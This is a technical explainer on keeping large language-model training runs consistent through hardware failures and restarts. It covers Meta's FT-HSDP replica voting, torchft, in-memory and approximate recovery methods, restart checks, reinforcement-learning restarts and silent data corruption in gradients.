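Meta's method, FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism), takes only the affected replica offline when a chip fails. The other replicas continue training while software rebuilds the affected one.

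Chips in the same position in different replicas hold the same slice of the model, and they exchange gradients only with one another. With 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, the all-reduce between replicas consists of 8,192 separate exchanges among 12 chips each. The chips in each exchange pass pieces of the sum around a ring, so a failure near the end can leave some chips with the complete sum and others missing a piece of it.

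Salpekar and colleagues give an example with four replicas at the end of step 99. A chip in Replica 0 fails after it has exchanged gradients with its counterpart in Replica 1, but not with those in Replicas 2 and 3. Replica 1 has everything it needs to update its weights. In Replicas 2 and 3, the counterpart chip lacks its gradient sum, although the other chips may have theirs.

FT-HSDP handles this with a vote inside each replica. The vote resembles two-phase commit, a procedure that databases use to make sure that several machines either all make a change or all leave things as they were:

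1. The exchange finishes or fails, and no chip changes its weights yet. A chip that hears nothing for 60 seconds treats the exchange as failed.
2. A lead chip in each replica asks all the others whether their exchanges succeeded.
3. If every answer is yes, all chips in the replica apply the update and move on to the next step.
4. If any answer is no, all of them discard their gradients and retry the step. They have nothing to undo, because the weights have not changed.

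In the example, Replica 1 moves on to step 100, while Replicas 2 and 3 go back to retry step 99.

Without the vote, each chip would act on its own result. Most of Replica 2's chips would update their slices of the model, but the chip without a sum would not. The replica's live memory would then hold a mixture of old and new slices, like the half-overwritten checkpoint described earlier, and the mixture could be just as hard to notice.

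The vote keeps each replica internally consistent, but replicas can still differ from one another. Suppose a weight is 1.000 in every replica and step 99 should lower it by 0.002, but only Replica 1 applies the update. Replica 1 now has 0.998, while Replicas 2 and 3 still have 1.000. If all three then applied the same updates, the gap would last for the rest of the run, because replicas exchange gradients and never compare weights. Only one replica writes the durable checkpoint, so evaluators would test whichever version that replica held. This failure is possible but not documented, and FT-HSDP includes a further procedure to prevent it.

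### Catching up with a zero gradient

At the start of each step, every replica reports the number of its next step to a coordinating service. Replicas with the highest number carry on training. The others copy the current state from them and contribute a gradient of zero.

In another of Meta's examples, Replicas 0, 1 and 2 are about to train step 100, and Replica 3 is still at step 96. While the others compute step 100, Replica 3 copies their weights and optimizer values from the end of step 99. It can do this safely because the weights stay fixed until the end of the step. Suppose the three working replicas then compute gradients of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for some weight. Replica 3 sends 0, and all four receive the sum, 0.6. They apply the same update to the same weights, so they start step 101 identical. (The software has to divide the sum by three, the number of replicas that trained, and not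 by four.)

Replica 3 never has to repeat steps 96 to 99. The other replicas rarely have to wait for it, because copying usually takes less time than a step.

This procedure also handles the half-finished exchange. Replicas 2 and 3 copy the state from Replica 1 and send zeros for one step, so step 100 uses only Replica 1's data. The batch for that step is unusually small, but the weights agree again afterwards. If Replica 1 failed before anyone could copy from it, Replicas 2 and 3 would both be at step 99 and could retry it.

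Meta's engineers also required the software to train on each batch exactly once. A rebuilt replica therefore copies its weights from another replica but reads its data position from the small file that the run writes at every step, so it resumes its own share of the text where it stopped. A replica that fails unusually often could still have text left when the others finish, though Meta has rarely seen this.

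The half-finished exchange complicates this rule because replica 1's completed sum already includes what the other three replicas learned from their batches in step 99. If they train on those batches again, that text counts twice. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain how the software handles this case. A few repeated batches would hardly affect a model trained on trillions of tokens, but anyone who needs an exact account of the training data would have to find out whether any were repeated.

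### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, on 12 replicas training a model with several trillion weights. When the engineers killed one replica, all training stopped for about three minutes, then resumed on the other 11 with each GPU working as fast as before.

The engineers had expected a shorter stop, with 60 seconds to detect the failure, a few seconds to rebuild the connections and about 20 seconds to retrain the step. A software bug added 45 seconds. A system that smooths abrupt changes in the cluster's power use added another 45 when it reacted to 98,000 GPUs stalling together. The engineers then fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power-smoothing delay. They expected a stop of about 1.5 minutes after these changes, but had not yet repeated the test.

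To estimate the benefit, Salpekar and colleagues assume a failure every 18 minutes and a repair time of ten minutes. The cluster is stopped for three of those ten minutes and runs on 11 of its 12 replicas for the other seven. It runs at full strength for the remaining eight minutes of the cycle, so its effective training time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%,

compared with 44% for conventional restarts. (The formula in the paper has 11/18 where it needs 11/12. As printed, it would give 68%.)

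This estimate leaves out the roughly 100 seconds that the other replicas were held up when the lost one rejoined. With that delay included, the cluster stops for about 4.7 minutes per failure, and the effective time falls to 72%. The expected fixes would raise it to 79%, so the headline figure is about right for the improved software but too high for the version Meta tested. If failures came only every 50 minutes, the lower rate worked out earlier, the same three-minute stop would give an effective time of 93%, and conventional restarts would already reach 80%.

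A test with one clean failure cannot cover rarer sequences, such as a second replica failing while the first is catching up. Meta also emulated a cluster of this size on ordinary processors, which exposed many bugs before the GPUs were available. In one case, engineers cut the time replicas needed to agree on which of them were healthy from nine seconds to 0.7 seconds. But the emulation often skips the model's arithmetic, so it is better at finding slow or broken coordination than errors in the model's weights.

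### Whether the model comes out the same

Even with consistent weights, a run that keeps losing replicas learns from a varying amount of text per step. To test whether this harms the model, Meta used 256 GPUs to train smaller models, each with 3 billion active parameters (the weights used for any one token), on 500 billion tokens. After the first 200 billion tokens, the engineers began killing one or three replicas at a time and left them out for up to 4,000 steps.

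They also tried reducing the learning rate while replicas were missing. A gradient averaged over less text is noisier, and the noise grows with one over the square root of the amount of text. Multiplying the learning rate by

√(working replicas ÷ all replicas)

therefore keeps the random part of each update about the same size. With nine of 12 replicas working, the factor is 0.87. This correction generally worked better than reducing the learning rate in direct proportion to the number of replicas.

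Over the whole run, Salpekar and colleagues could not distinguish the models trained with failures from the one trained without them. Over shorter stretches, the loss fluctuated after failures, more so when three replicas were missing. The square-root correction smoothed out these fluctuations. Even in the harshest setting, accuracy eventually returned to the baseline.

These results are reassuring about general ability, though they may not extrapolate from 256 GPUs to 100,000. They provide no direct evidence about safety, because Meta measured only the training loss and performance on four evaluation sets (coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text), none of which tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. A missing replica mostly amounts to a smaller batch, and there is no obvious reason why that would change a model's safety without also changing its coding and mathematics.

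Missing replicas do affect the timing of evaluations. If, as Meta assumes, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and causes a three-minute stop, an average step would process about 4% less text than planned. An evaluation scheduled for step 50,000 would then test a model that had seen that much less text, so the run record needs a count of tokens as well as steps.

### The same vote in open-source software

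PyTorch's *torchft* makes a similar method available to other developers. Workers send regular signals to show that they are running, a central server called the lighthouse tracks which replicas are available, and a returning replica copies its state from a healthy one. In *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD report using torchft on hundreds of AMD GPUs, far fewer than in Meta's test.

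According to the documentation for PyTorch's *Manager*, the component that runs the training loop, every worker in a replica votes by calling `should_commit` after the backward pass and before the weight update. If any worker had an error, the function returns false to all workers in that replica, and they skip the update. Different replicas may get different results, as in FT-HSDP.

The documentation also shows how a badly written training script could defeat this protection. When an all-reduce fails, torchft records the error without interrupting the script, marks the exchange as finished and skips any later exchanges. The gradient left in memory may be corrupted. A script that updated the weights without calling `should_commit` could therefore train on a corrupted gradient, turning a fail-stop failure into a silent one. PyTorch recommends an optimizer wrapper that makes the call automatically.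 Anyone reviewing a run that uses torchft should check that the script includes either the wrapper or the call.

torchft can also treat the training data less strictly than Meta does. PyTorch describes its data sampler as "inherently lossy": it sometimes drops batches when a replica rejoins, and while a replica is down, nobody trains on its share of the data. This could unbalance training on a small dataset. It matters less on a very large one, but a team cannot assume that the model saw everything on its data list.

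Some designs deliberately let the replicas' weights differ, so a mismatch is not in itself a fault. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, groups of chips train separately and send fragments of their weights to a synchronising program, which combines one fragment at a time. That program runs on machines that have no AI chips and so have fewer parts that can fail. If one group fails, the others keep training.

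### When a network card fails

A machine can also fail partially, losing a network card while the rest of it keeps working. *SHIFT* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, which attributes 15.8% of its training failures to network problems. Since a GPU server usually has several network cards, the obvious remedy is to resend the data through another one.

The sender, however, cannot tell whether the data never arrived or whether it arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost. If the sender resends data that did arrive, the second copy may overwrite memory that the receiver is already using for something else. Lin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem in every case if it uses standard cards, makes no extra copy of the data and has no information about the state of the receiving card.

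The SHIFT software gets around this problem by relying on how NVIDIA's communication library normally works. The library sends a block of data and then a separate notification, and the receiver does not use the data until the notification arrives, so resending the data before then is harmless. Other libraries signal completion by adding to a counter, and a repeated message could be counted twice. In those cases SHIFT reports an error and lets the job fail, which loses time but avoids corrupting the gradient.

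### Weights left half-updated

Hardware can also fail during the weight update. This does no harm in a conventional restart, because the software discards the contents of memory and reloads a checkpoint. FT-HSDP likewise rebuilds the whole affected replica from a healthy one.

Keeping the weights in memory saves time after a crash, but it is dangerous if the crash came during the update, because some weights are then new and others old. *Leto* describes a system that keeps weights in memory when a training process crashes but its GPU still works. A separate program holds the weights in GPU memory, and a standby process takes over without reloading them.

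Leto prevents this by dividing the update into small chunks. Before changing a chunk, it stores the old values. Afterwards it marks the chunk as complete and updates redundant data that it can use to reconstruct unreadable parts of memory. On recovery, it restores the interrupted chunk and finishes the update from there. In a test with a 6.9-billion-weight model, Leto made each step 0.6% longer, while saving a full copy before each update made it about 7% longer.

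To test the protection, the developers trained that model for 100 steps and, every ten steps, killed a process during the weight update. They also made parts of memory unreadable to mimic a memory fault. Without the chunk-by-chunk procedure, the redundant data no longer matched the half-updated weights, so the software reconstructed the missing parts incorrectly. The loss became abnormal at the next step and then became NaN. With the procedure, the loss matched that of an undisturbed run.

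This is the clearest experimental evidence that an interrupted update can ruin a model, though the developers had switched off the protection to cause the damage. The damage was also easy to see. If no memory had been lost, the weights would have been a mixture of values from two neighbouring steps, which might have been much harder to notice.

Such interruptions should be fairly rare. Without Leto's extra work, the update took 47 milliseconds of a 12.6-second step in the developers' measurements, so about one failure in 270 would fall within it. At that rate, a run with Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions would have one or two during an update. The share will differ for other models and clusters, but a large run could still be interrupted during an update.

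With a failure every ten minutes, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, at least 3.6 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based alternative. The largest real cluster tested had 72 GPUs, and the result for 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation. The run still has to return to a checkpoint if the power fails or a machine is destroyed.

### Rebuilding lost layers approximately

All the methods so far try to recover the exact weights. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, accept an approximation instead. They had in mind training on cheap rented machines in several places, where every copy of one pipeline stage (a group of neighbouring layers) might disappear together. Their method, CheckFree, replaces the lost stage *i* with a weighted average of the stages on either side:

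*W*ᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁*W*ᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁*W*ᵢ₊₁) ÷ (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁)

Here *W* is a stage's weights and ω is the squared size of its latest gradient, so the neighbour that still has more to learn counts for more. The method works because neighbouring layers do partly similar jobs. Recovery takes about 30 seconds and needs no checkpoint.

The first and last stages have only one neighbour each. An extended version, CheckFree+, swaps the order of the first two stages and of the last two for half of the training data. Each neighbour then learns enough of the outer stage's function to replace it.

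Blagoev and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 30,000 steps, with each stage having a 16% chance of failing every hour. They chose this rate as a stress test and expect real ones to be much lower. The model's perplexity on web text, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 16.07 without failures, 17.59 with CheckFree and 17.07 with CheckFree+. In tests on a smaller model, CheckFree+ reached a target loss sooner than the exact methods at a 5% failure rate, but at 16% it was slower than a method that keeps a working duplicate of each stage.

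The approximation makes sense for cheap training on unreliable machines but is a poor fit for a run whose safety results have to remain valid. Blagoev and colleagues note that the final weights are drastically different from those of an undisturbed run, even where performance is similar. Perplexity would not show whether the model's behaviour had changed in a dangerous way, so evaluators would have good reason to repeat any safety evaluation done before the repair. CheckFree also can't rebuild two neighbouring stages that vanish together, which could easily happen if one power fault took out the machines holding both.

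### Comparing the methods on one cluster

Developers usually test a recovery method on the kind of training they built it for. Aljbab and Barrak compared eight methods across seven ways of dividing the work. The results below come from ordinary all-reduce training, where each GPU had about 205 megabytes of state to save:

| Method | Slowdown in normal training | Time to restore the state | Steps to repeat |
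|---|---|---|---|
| Save to disk every 100 steps | 0.48% | about 0.16 s | about 50 |
| Copy to another machine's memory every 100 steps | 3.78% | about 0.02 s | about 50 |
| Keep two copies in other machines' memory | 6.75% | about 0.02 s | about 50 |
| Copy to another machine's memory at every step | 372% | about 0.02 s | about 0.5 |
| Save only after a warning of failure | none | about 0.9 s | almost none |

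A sudden loss gives no warning, so the method of saving after a warning, which otherwise looks best, will have saved nothing. Of the other methods, memory copies restore the state faster than disk, but only by a fraction of a second. Regrouping the surviving machines takes several seconds with any of these methods, so saving to disk is usually the better choice at this size because it uses fewer resources.

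The 372% slowdown comes from a simple implementation in which training waits for every copy. ByteDance's system also copies the state at every step but hardly pauses training. Depending on how the work was divided, copying to another machine's memory every 100 steps slowed training by 3.7% to 176%.

The study used only eight GPUs, with at most 2.7 gigabytes of state on each, so these figures are a poor guide to recovery in a frontier run. Most of the recovery times were also calculated rather than measured. Aljbab and Barrak observed training continue or resume in only ten of the 133 workable combinations. When they timed the data transfers separately, the transfers took 20% to 120% longer than calculated.

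The tests with several failures are more relevant to a correlated loss. Aljbab and Barrak killed two workers at once, or three at intervals of 30 seconds. Only the set-up in which machines average weights with their neighbours recovered consistently. Most of the others stopped permanently, partly because the test software could not regroup the survivors, a job that large clusters leave to separate control software. Keeping two extra copies of the state did not help, because the survivors got stuck in an all-reduce before the software could use the second copy.

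## Restarting a run and checking that it is still the same run

When the surviving machines can't continue without the lost hardware, the whole run stops and has to restart from a checkpoint. The restart can appear to work even though it has loaded the wrong optimizer values or resumed at the wrong place in the training text. This is worse than a failed restart, which does little harm because engineers notice it and try again. *CropCop* (2026), a paper on a small model that recognises plant diseases, describes safeguards to keep an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

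### The order of a restart

The order below draws mainly on ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery system:

1. Isolate the suspect machines. ByteRobust removes a machine immediately if a clear signal, such as a missing GPU, points to it. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so it tolerates a couple of alerts within five minutes before acting.
2. Bring in tested spares. ByteRobust's spares check their own hardware and install the training software in advance, then wait in a low-power mode. Wan and colleagues warn that ordinary rescheduling may bring in a degraded machine.
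3. Choose a checkpoint. This is normally the newest one, unless the team suspects that corruption had already entered it.
4. Compare every shard with the checksums in the manifest.
5. Restore every part of the training state and confirm the settings. CropCop's checkpoints include a fingerprint of the configuration, a short code that changes if any setting does.
6. Replay some steps that the run completed before the failure.
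7. Compare the new losses and gradient sizes with the logged ones.
8. Continue training, and enter the checkpoint, machines and code version in the run record.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model whose checkpoint from step 3,009 failed to load because of an error in saving a shard. Training resumed from step 2,909.

The replay usually takes no extra computation. A run that saves every 100 steps and fails at step 12,340 has to repeat the last 40 steps anyway, and the log already contains their losses if a copy survived outside the lost machines. If the failure came just after a save, the team can go back one checkpoint further. ByteDance's engineers sometimes do this after planned restarts to check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit.

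### What the first steps reveal

After a restart, the software computes the first loss before the optimizer changes the weights. Comparing that loss with the original run's therefore tests the weights, the text and any random choices in the forward pass. Wrong optimizer values or a wrong learning rate can affect only later losses, so comparing just the first one leaves much of the training state untested.

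Losing the optimizer values changes the size of the updates. Adam's two running averages start at zero, and the optimizer corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where *t* counts the steps so far. If a restart loses both the averages and the counter, *t* is 1 again and the first update is

−η*g*/√*g*² = ±η.

Every weight then moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In normal training, gradients that change sign partly cancel in the average, so most weights move by less.

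If a restart keeps the step counter but resets the averages to zero, the bias corrections are close to 1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the first update is 0.1η/√0.05, or about 0.45η. With β₂ = 0.999, another common setting, it is about 3.2η. The same mistake can therefore make the first updates too small or too large, depending on β₂.

A team that expects to lose the optimizer values can manage the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a change to the data mixture partway through training the largest one. The developers deliberately discarded the optimizer values, then raised the learning rate from a ten-thousandth of its peak back to the peak over 1,000 steps.

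*The Optimizer State Bug* (Robin, 2026) describes a restart that accidentally dropped a small model's optimizer values. The developer had changed the loading code to skip them, as a workaround for older checkpoints, and forgot to change it back. When the model restarted at step 8,500, its loss rose from 1.1–1.3 to 2.0–2.5 and its gradient shrank by more than half, with no error message.

Something was probably wrong with the weights, the data or the loss calculation, as well as the missing optimizer values that Robin blames. In a later restart, the loss was already 2.68 at the first logged step, before the optimizer could have had any effect.

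Errors in the learning-rate schedule are easier to find because training software normally logs the rate. If the step counter resets to zero, the run repeats its warm-up and barely learns at first. If the learning rate had already fallen to a tenth of its peak, the updates would be ten times too large once the warm-up ended.

Some low-precision runs also need a loss scale. Very small gradients round to zero in a 16-bit format called FP16, so the software multiplies the loss by a large number before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a gradient overflows, the software skips the update and lowers the scale, typically by half. A restart that reset the scale from 1,024 to 65,536 might skip six updates while halving it back down. If the scale were too low, small gradients would vanish without any skipped updates to reveal it. (The BF16 format covers a wider range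 and usually needs no loss scale, but 8-bit formats bring scaling factors back.)

The loss scale also helped engineers choose where to restart OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 GPUs and released in 2022 with its logbook. According to a summary of Meta's paper, *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, the run needed at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. When training became unstable, the scale tended to collapse towards zero. The engineers then lowered the learning rate and restarted from a checkpoint where the scale was still at least 1.

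Some models made of specialised sub-networks, or experts, spread work evenly by giving each expert a bias, which the software adjusts after every step. These biases are also part of the run's state, but the optimizer does not handle them, so a save routine could easily omit them. In this hypothetical failure, too much text would go to a few experts after the restart, until the biases recovered. Token counts for each expert would show the imbalance, perhaps before the loss did.

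### Random numbers and the place in the text

Losing the random-number state matters most in runs that keep making random choices, for example by switching off some of the model's connections at each step. Many large pre-training runs make few such choices after the start. Giving every chip the same random numbers can be more serious. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and mentions a bug that "quietly sabotages your training". *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that chips that shared layers of the model all used the same random seed. The team found the bug only after a trillion tokens, when the model was performing worse than expected, and had to start the run again.

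A wrong data position is harder still to notice. Skipped text does not show up in the loss, and text that the model has seen once before may lower the loss only slightly. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) says in its training material that the same seed, data files and mixture proportions should produce the same batch on every chip in every run. A team can test this by saving a fingerprint of each batch and comparing the fingerprints during the replay.

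A change in the number of machines can force a change in batch size, which can upset a run's position in the training data. Marin, an open project, trained a model with 32 billion weights on Google's TPU chips, starting with four groups of chips and batches of 8,192 text sequences. At step 18,500 it dropped to three groups and had to reduce the batch size to 7,680, which is divisible by three. It returned to 8,192 at step 21,010, after moving to other hardware.

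If the software had then calculated its position in the data by multiplying the step number by the current batch size, it would have skipped 2,510 × 512 = 1,285,120 sequences, or about 5.3 billion tokens. Marin reports no such error, but this risk is why a checkpoint has to store the position itself.

A run's saved position in its training data may include text set aside for later batches. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes skipping an update when the loss spikes and putting its data back into later batches. A restart would lose that data if the saved position didn't record which text still had to be put back.

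Even training on the same text in a different order can change the model. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, explains why this happens in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on a smaller dataset. With an optimizer that has no memory, swapping two batches changes the result in proportion to η², where η is the learning rate. Adam's averages weight recent gradients differently from older ones, so the change is proportional to η, which is much larger than η² when η is small. Sweeney finds that this effect can reverse a close comparison between two models.

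Marin's log records that near step 190,000, the loss on training text shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text was unaffected. The team concluded that its shuffling method had produced long stretches of similar text. If the same pattern appeared just after a restart, the data order would be a more likely cause than the weights.

### Why a correct restart may not match exactly

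A run may fail to reproduce its logged losses even if the team has restored everything correctly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

In an all-reduce, the communication software chooses the order in which to combine values to suit the network. A failed network card or a change in bandwidth can therefore alter the result slightly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran the same training configuration for 100 steps on each of five network layouts (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026). The losses on the other four layouts were mostly within about 0.01 of those on the first.

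Zheng and colleagues also compared 64 GPUs with 128. These differences were far larger, plotted on a scale from −1.5 to 1, and exceeded the effect of a defective GPU in the same test. Differences this large probably reflect more than rounding. The researchers explain that, at different scales, training software divides the model differently and combines different operations.

If a run has to move to a replacement cluster of a different size, ByteDance's software can convert the checkpoint. *Goku* (2025), a report on video-generating models, describes this switch as seamless, but the team can no longer expect the replayed losses to match the log. The team can instead run the restored model on a fixed set of text without updating the weights, and compare the result with one from before the hardware loss. Rounding differences cannot build up from step to step in this test, but it does not check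 the optimizer values.

ByteDance avoids much of the uncertainty by fixing the order of additions throughout production training. Its engineers lock the communication method and the number of channels, and use versions of each operation that always add in the same order. Zheng and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step, while debugging took 70% less time. After a restart on the same number of healthy machines, the losses should then match bit for bit. (The same property makes deterministic replay useful for finding faulty chips.)

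Other teams need a tolerance, which they can set by repeating the same steps several times on healthy machines. A tolerance of 0.01 would easily have caught the jump in Robin's run, but not a small skip in the data.

### Changes that enter at a restart

Engineers often use a restart to change the experiment. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, partly because of faults and partly for engineers' adjustments. ByteRobust stops training immediately for an urgent bug fix. It holds less urgent changes, such as a faster version of an operation, until the next failure. If no failure occurs within a set window, 24 hours by default, it applies them anyway. A database records every change.

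This practice avoids unnecessary stops. If unexpected interruptions came at random at Llama 3's rate, the chance of a full day without one would be about 1 in 2,300, so almost every waiting change would be applied at a restart after a failure. In two large ByteDance jobs, such changes raised the share of the chips' computing power used for training to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level.

The drawback is that an outage can bring in new machines and new code together. If the training loss then behaves strangely, either could be the cause, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. ByteRobust undoes recent code changes if training keeps failing, and this resolved 9.2% of failures in 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs. But it can only do this when something visibly fails. A change that altered the data order or switched off a monitor might not cause any failure, and after a large outage the engineers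 on duty would probably be busy with the hardware.

A team can separate the two changes with little delay by restarting with the old code, replaying known steps, and applying the waiting changes only after the losses match. ByteRobust's method of updating code in place took 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, compared with almost 13 minutes for queuing the whole job again. After a large outage, an extra minute seems well worth it. Some code changes alter the rounding, so the comparison after the update may need a tolerance.

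Marin's log shows that a run can differ from what its team believes it to be. At step 72,233 the team added a filter to limit unusually large updates, then accidentally left it off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000. According to the log, this may have contributed to the instability at that time. The filter judged each update against the previous 128, so when the team later tried to rescue the run, it had to rebuild that history from an older checkpoint for the filter to work properly. The loss stayed stable for a few thousand steps, then the spikes returned.

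In another error, the model trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team had corrected its data-preparation code to exclude them, but the cluster still held a copy of the data from before the correction. Even so, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on the usual version of the test, because the questions it had seen were in a different format. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated 32,000 steps with cleaner data and a better shuffling method. The original data would have looked clean in a run record that listed only the code version.

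### Restarts that bring the trouble back

A run restarted from a checkpoint saved shortly before a loss spike can spike again, as the logs of K2-Horizon's largest model show. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. The loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but it hit further spikes and resumed more than forty times from step 200,500. Going back to step 200,000 finally got it past those spikes.

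The developers set no limit on repeated restarts because they wanted a string of failures to draw an engineer's attention to a bad checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Resiliency*, a guide to the company's training software, recommends a limit to avoid endless loops. The default is three restarts within a job and two new job launches. NVIDIA's approach seems safer when nobody is watching the run. K2-Horizon's monitor checked the loss only every 30 minutes, so forty failed attempts could waste as much as 20 hours.

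The spikes did not always begin at the same step, and one attempt avoided the spike, so the replays were evidently not bit-for-bit identical. Restarting from step 196,000 also produced a second version of the checkpoint at step 199,500, and later restarts from that version continued without a spike. The run record therefore has to identify each checkpoint by its branch as well as its step number, or an evaluator could test a version of the model that the team has since discarded.

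The final loss curve omits most of this history. In the first phase of training K2-Horizon's largest model, 184 of the 267 loss spikes happened on branches that the developers later abandoned. *K2-Horizon* includes spikes on abandoned branches in its count, following *K2-V2* (2025), the report on its predecessor.

### Restarting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a reward service scores the attempts, and a trainer updates the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often some machines generate attempts while others train. The state to restore then includes half-finished attempts and their tools, finished attempts that the trainer has not yet used, and the version of the weights on every machine.

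Suppose the trainer fails at version 57 and its last checkpoint holds version 50. The generating machines still have version 57, so the trainer would receive attempts from a model seven updates ahead of its own. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* that this mismatch affects the training results. The run then has to return everything to version 50 and generate the attempts again.

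The RobustRL paper recommends saving at every step, because a step in reinforcement learning can last minutes or even hours, while each save pauses the trainer for less than five seconds. RobustRL restarts only the part that failed, so if the trainer fails, the other machines keep generating attempts. On 256 GPUs, with failures injected at 10% of steps, RobustRL spent over 80% of the time on useful work, compared with 60% for ByteRobust, which restarts the whole job.

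Failures are also harder to recognise in this kind of training, because a generating machine may be idle while it waits for a search engine or another tool. After 60 seconds without output, RobustRL therefore checks whether the machine responds before treating it as failed.

Discarding every interrupted attempt would bias training towards short tasks. A machine that fails at random once every ten hours on average would interrupt about 1.7% of ten-minute attempts and 18% of two-hour ones. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on training models to act as agents, reports that even a low rate of injected failures affected about 9% of attempts and visibly changed the model's validation results.

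Belayer saves the completed part of each attempt so that the model can continue from there. If a machine fails during an action, such as changing a file, and the software cannot tell whether the action took effect, repeating it might make the change twice. Belayer instead returns to a known earlier state and lets the model continue from there.

The reward service needs the same care. If it went down and the software recorded each missing score as zero, the trainer would treat good attempts as bad ones. If it came back with an older version of its scoring rules, scores from before and after the outage would no longer be comparable. Both failures are possible, though not documented. They could affect safety more directly than the loss of a few pre-training batches, because developers use these scores to teach a model which requests to refuse. If an attempt has no score, the trainer should wait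 for the score or discard the attempt. The software should also store each score with the version of the service that produced it.

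## What silent hardware errors do to a model

A restarted machine that computes wrongly can damage the model even if the team restored every part of the training state correctly. The harm from this silent data corruption depends on how large the error is, where it occurs and how much training remains.

### From one wrong multiplication to every replica

Large models commonly train in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number, as a power of two) and seven for the digits. A flipped digit bit changes a number by at most half, but a flipped exponent bit can change it far more. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit *j* multiplies the number by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. For the lowest five exponent bits (*j* = 0 to 4), the factors are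 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

If a chip gets one multiplication wrong in the forward pass, the wrong product goes into a sum that becomes one of the thousands of numbers representing a token inside a layer. Later layers use that number, and attention, which passes information between tokens, can spread the error to later tokens in the same text. But the model repeatedly rescales these numbers, which weakens many errors, and the affected text is a tiny part of the batch. The error reaches the weights only indirectly, by changing some predictions and therefore the gradient.

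In the backward pass, an error goes straight into the gradient. Say three replicas should compute gradients of 0.00002, −0.00001 and 0.00005 for one weight, but a fault flips exponent bit 3 of the last number and turns it into 0.0128. After the all-reduce, every replica uses an average of 0.00427 instead of 0.00002, which is more than 200 times too large. All three then make the same wrong update, so their weights still match and comparing them would not reveal the error.

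Adam limits the immediate damage. A gradient far larger than all those before it dominates both running averages, *m* and *v*, so the update is about 0.45η with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. This is about the same as after a restart that resets the averages to zero, and no larger than an ordinary update. But the error stays in the averages, so over the following steps *m* keeps pushing the weight in the same direction, by about 6η in total, while the inflated *v* slows the weight's learning to a fraction of its normal speed for roughly 100 steps. With β₂ = 0.999, the total push is about 30η, and *v* takes thousands of steps to recover.

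How far an error in the weight update itself, after the all-reduce, spreads depends on how the chips divide the work. If each replica updates its own copy of the weights, only one replica goes wrong, and comparing the copies would expose the error. If the chips divide the update among themselves and then share the results, as in Llama 3's layout, the wrong weight spreads to every chip that receives those results.

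### Fifteen faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they gave wrong results. Some had passed at first and started failing after use in training. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

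The researchers measured the errors at three levels. Within single layers, they compared the faulty machine's output from every attention and feed-forward block with the correct output, then overwrote it with the correct values so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On node 11, the worst, an average of 2.9% of the attention values in the forward pass were wrong, while on several others the share was below one in a billion. Some errors were very large. At the worst moment on node 9, errors in attention averaged 119 times the correct value. Errors also came in bursts, separated by long stretches without any.

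At the second level, the researchers let errors build up through one training step and compared the resulting gradient *g*′ with the correct gradient *g*. They then copied the correct weights across before the next step. Their measure was

‖*g*′ − *g*‖ ÷ ‖*g*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The highest value in any step was 5.1%, again on node 11. No other machine exceeded 3.7%.

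For the third level, Ma and colleagues trained without correcting any errors. The pre-training loss stayed nearly identical to that of the healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly for about 450 steps, then drifted quickly. Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only starts the drift, and that the training process itself then increases it. A harmless change in rounding would probably cause similar drift, so drifting weights alone are poor evidence of damage.

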